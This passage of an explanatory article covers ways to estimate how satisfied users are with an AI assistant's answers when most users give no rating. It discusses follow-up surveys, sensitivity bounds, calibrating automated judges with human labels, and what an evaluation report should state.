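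They also suggest a compromise between assuming the worst case and assuming that the remaining non-responders are like everyone else who was followed up. The analyst gives a fraction δ of them the extreme value and the rest the responders' average. In the example with 10,000 users, setting δ to a quarter puts satisfaction between 58% and 67%. If the team would release the version at anything above 55%, the decision to release holds until δ reaches about 36%. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) develops bounds from the same mixture idea.

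Follow-up relies on people giving the answer they would have given at the start. Coppock and colleagues call this outcome stability and note that it can fail, for example, when the follow-up uses a different survey method, offers a payment that affects the answers, or comes after a long delay. Delay is a particular worry with AI advice because a user may discover the next day that it was wrong. Sending the follow-up request soon, with the original conversation attached, should help.

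### What else the money could buy

Follow-up isn't the only way to learn about silent users, and it may not be the cheapest.

| Source of data | Cost | What the team must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up of random silent users | High per answer, with repeated contacts or payments | Opinions haven't changed since the answer, and people who ignore the follow-up resemble those who reply, unless the team reports bounds |
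| Random invitations to rate | Low, apart from annoying some users | The invitation doesn't change opinions, and it persuades equal shares of silent satisfied and dissatisfied users |
| Paid panel | A predictable price per judgement | Panel members judge as users would, on prompts like theirs |
| Automated judge with human labels | Very low per answer, plus the cost of the labels | The labels measure the target outcome and come from a sample with known chances |

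Random invitations are easy to run, but careless analysis can bias the results. If giving a rating makes people more likely to return the next day, and the analyst keeps only users who return, the remaining invited and uninvited users are no longer comparable. *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection* (Elwert and Segarra, 2020) shows that an instrument (here, the invitation) generally fails when the analysis selects on a consequence of the treatment (here, giving a rating).

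Panel members answer almost every question because they are paid to, but they are a selected group, like the raters developers hire to train reward models. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* raises a similar doubt about official surveys in which small businesses effectively opt in. A panel is better for checking whether code runs than for estimating how many customers are annoyed.

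### Automated judges calibrated on human labels

An automated judge can grade every answer, including those from users who left. Pinterest's labels from a language model cost about 95% less than human ones. A random sample of human labels can correct the judge's errors, by the same method that Sargent and colleagues apply to pairwise votes:

corrected average = judge's average over all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

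Suppose a judge passes 70% of 100,000 answers. In a random sample of 400 of them, the judge passes 72% and people pass 63%, a difference of 9 points. The corrected figure is therefore 70 − 9 = 61%. If the judge and the people disagree on 15% of the sample, the standard error is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.4 from the human labels alone. The gain is modest because the judge makes many errors.

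This is the doubly robust estimator with the judge as the outcome model. The team chose which answers people would label, so it knows p exactly, and a bad judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Voluntary ratings can't serve as the human labels, because p would then be unknown. Xia and colleagues trace the method back to survey statistics of the 1970s.

Estimates from a labeller that agrees closely with people still need the correction. Yue and Vance calculated how wrong a labeller could be about toxicity in their news comments while scoring 0.9 out of 1 on a standard measure of agreement. The human labels show toxicity falling by 0.12 points with each level of reply, but the labeller's could show it falling by 1.30 or rising by 1.65.

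A small uniform sample of human labels can also miss the few cases that matter most. In simulated audits, PPI++, a widely used form of the correction, gave 95% intervals that contained the right value as little as 55% of the time. Yue and Vance's method asks people to label the comments that most affect the result and are hardest to predict, then weights the labels using the known sampling probabilities. Its intervals were reliable with 250 or more labels.

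Judges also need checking after launch, because model providers update them. Dobi and colleagues compare the judge's labels with the majority of three human labels before using it for a new policy. Afterwards, they have people label a random part of each day's sample.

Even a perfectly calibrated judge measures only what its human labels measure. If reviewers supplied the labels, the result is the share of answers that reviewers would approve. A team that wants to know about satisfaction could use its follow-up replies as the labels and put bounds on the result to account for the people who didn't reply.

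### What a report should state

Readers can't judge a corrected figure without knowing how the team obtained it. For the follow-up in which 60% replied, a report could give the central estimate of 64% with these details:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Share of the new version's 10,000 users who were satisfied with its answer |
| Selection path | Users chose whether to rate. The team contacted a random 475 of the 9,500 who didn't, and 285 replied |
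| Logged variables | The weights use only whether the user had rated. The team compared topics and crashes with the full log |
| Share recorded | 5% of users rated, and 60% of those contacted replied |
| Weight range | 1 for ratings and 33 for replies, with an effective sample size of 315 out of 785 |
| Sensitivity range | 58% to 67% if a quarter of the people who ignored the follow-up have extreme outcomes, and 39% to 77% if all of them do |

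The sensitivity range doesn't include sampling error, which should be reported separately. With 285 replies, sampling error adds about 5 points on either side of the 64%.
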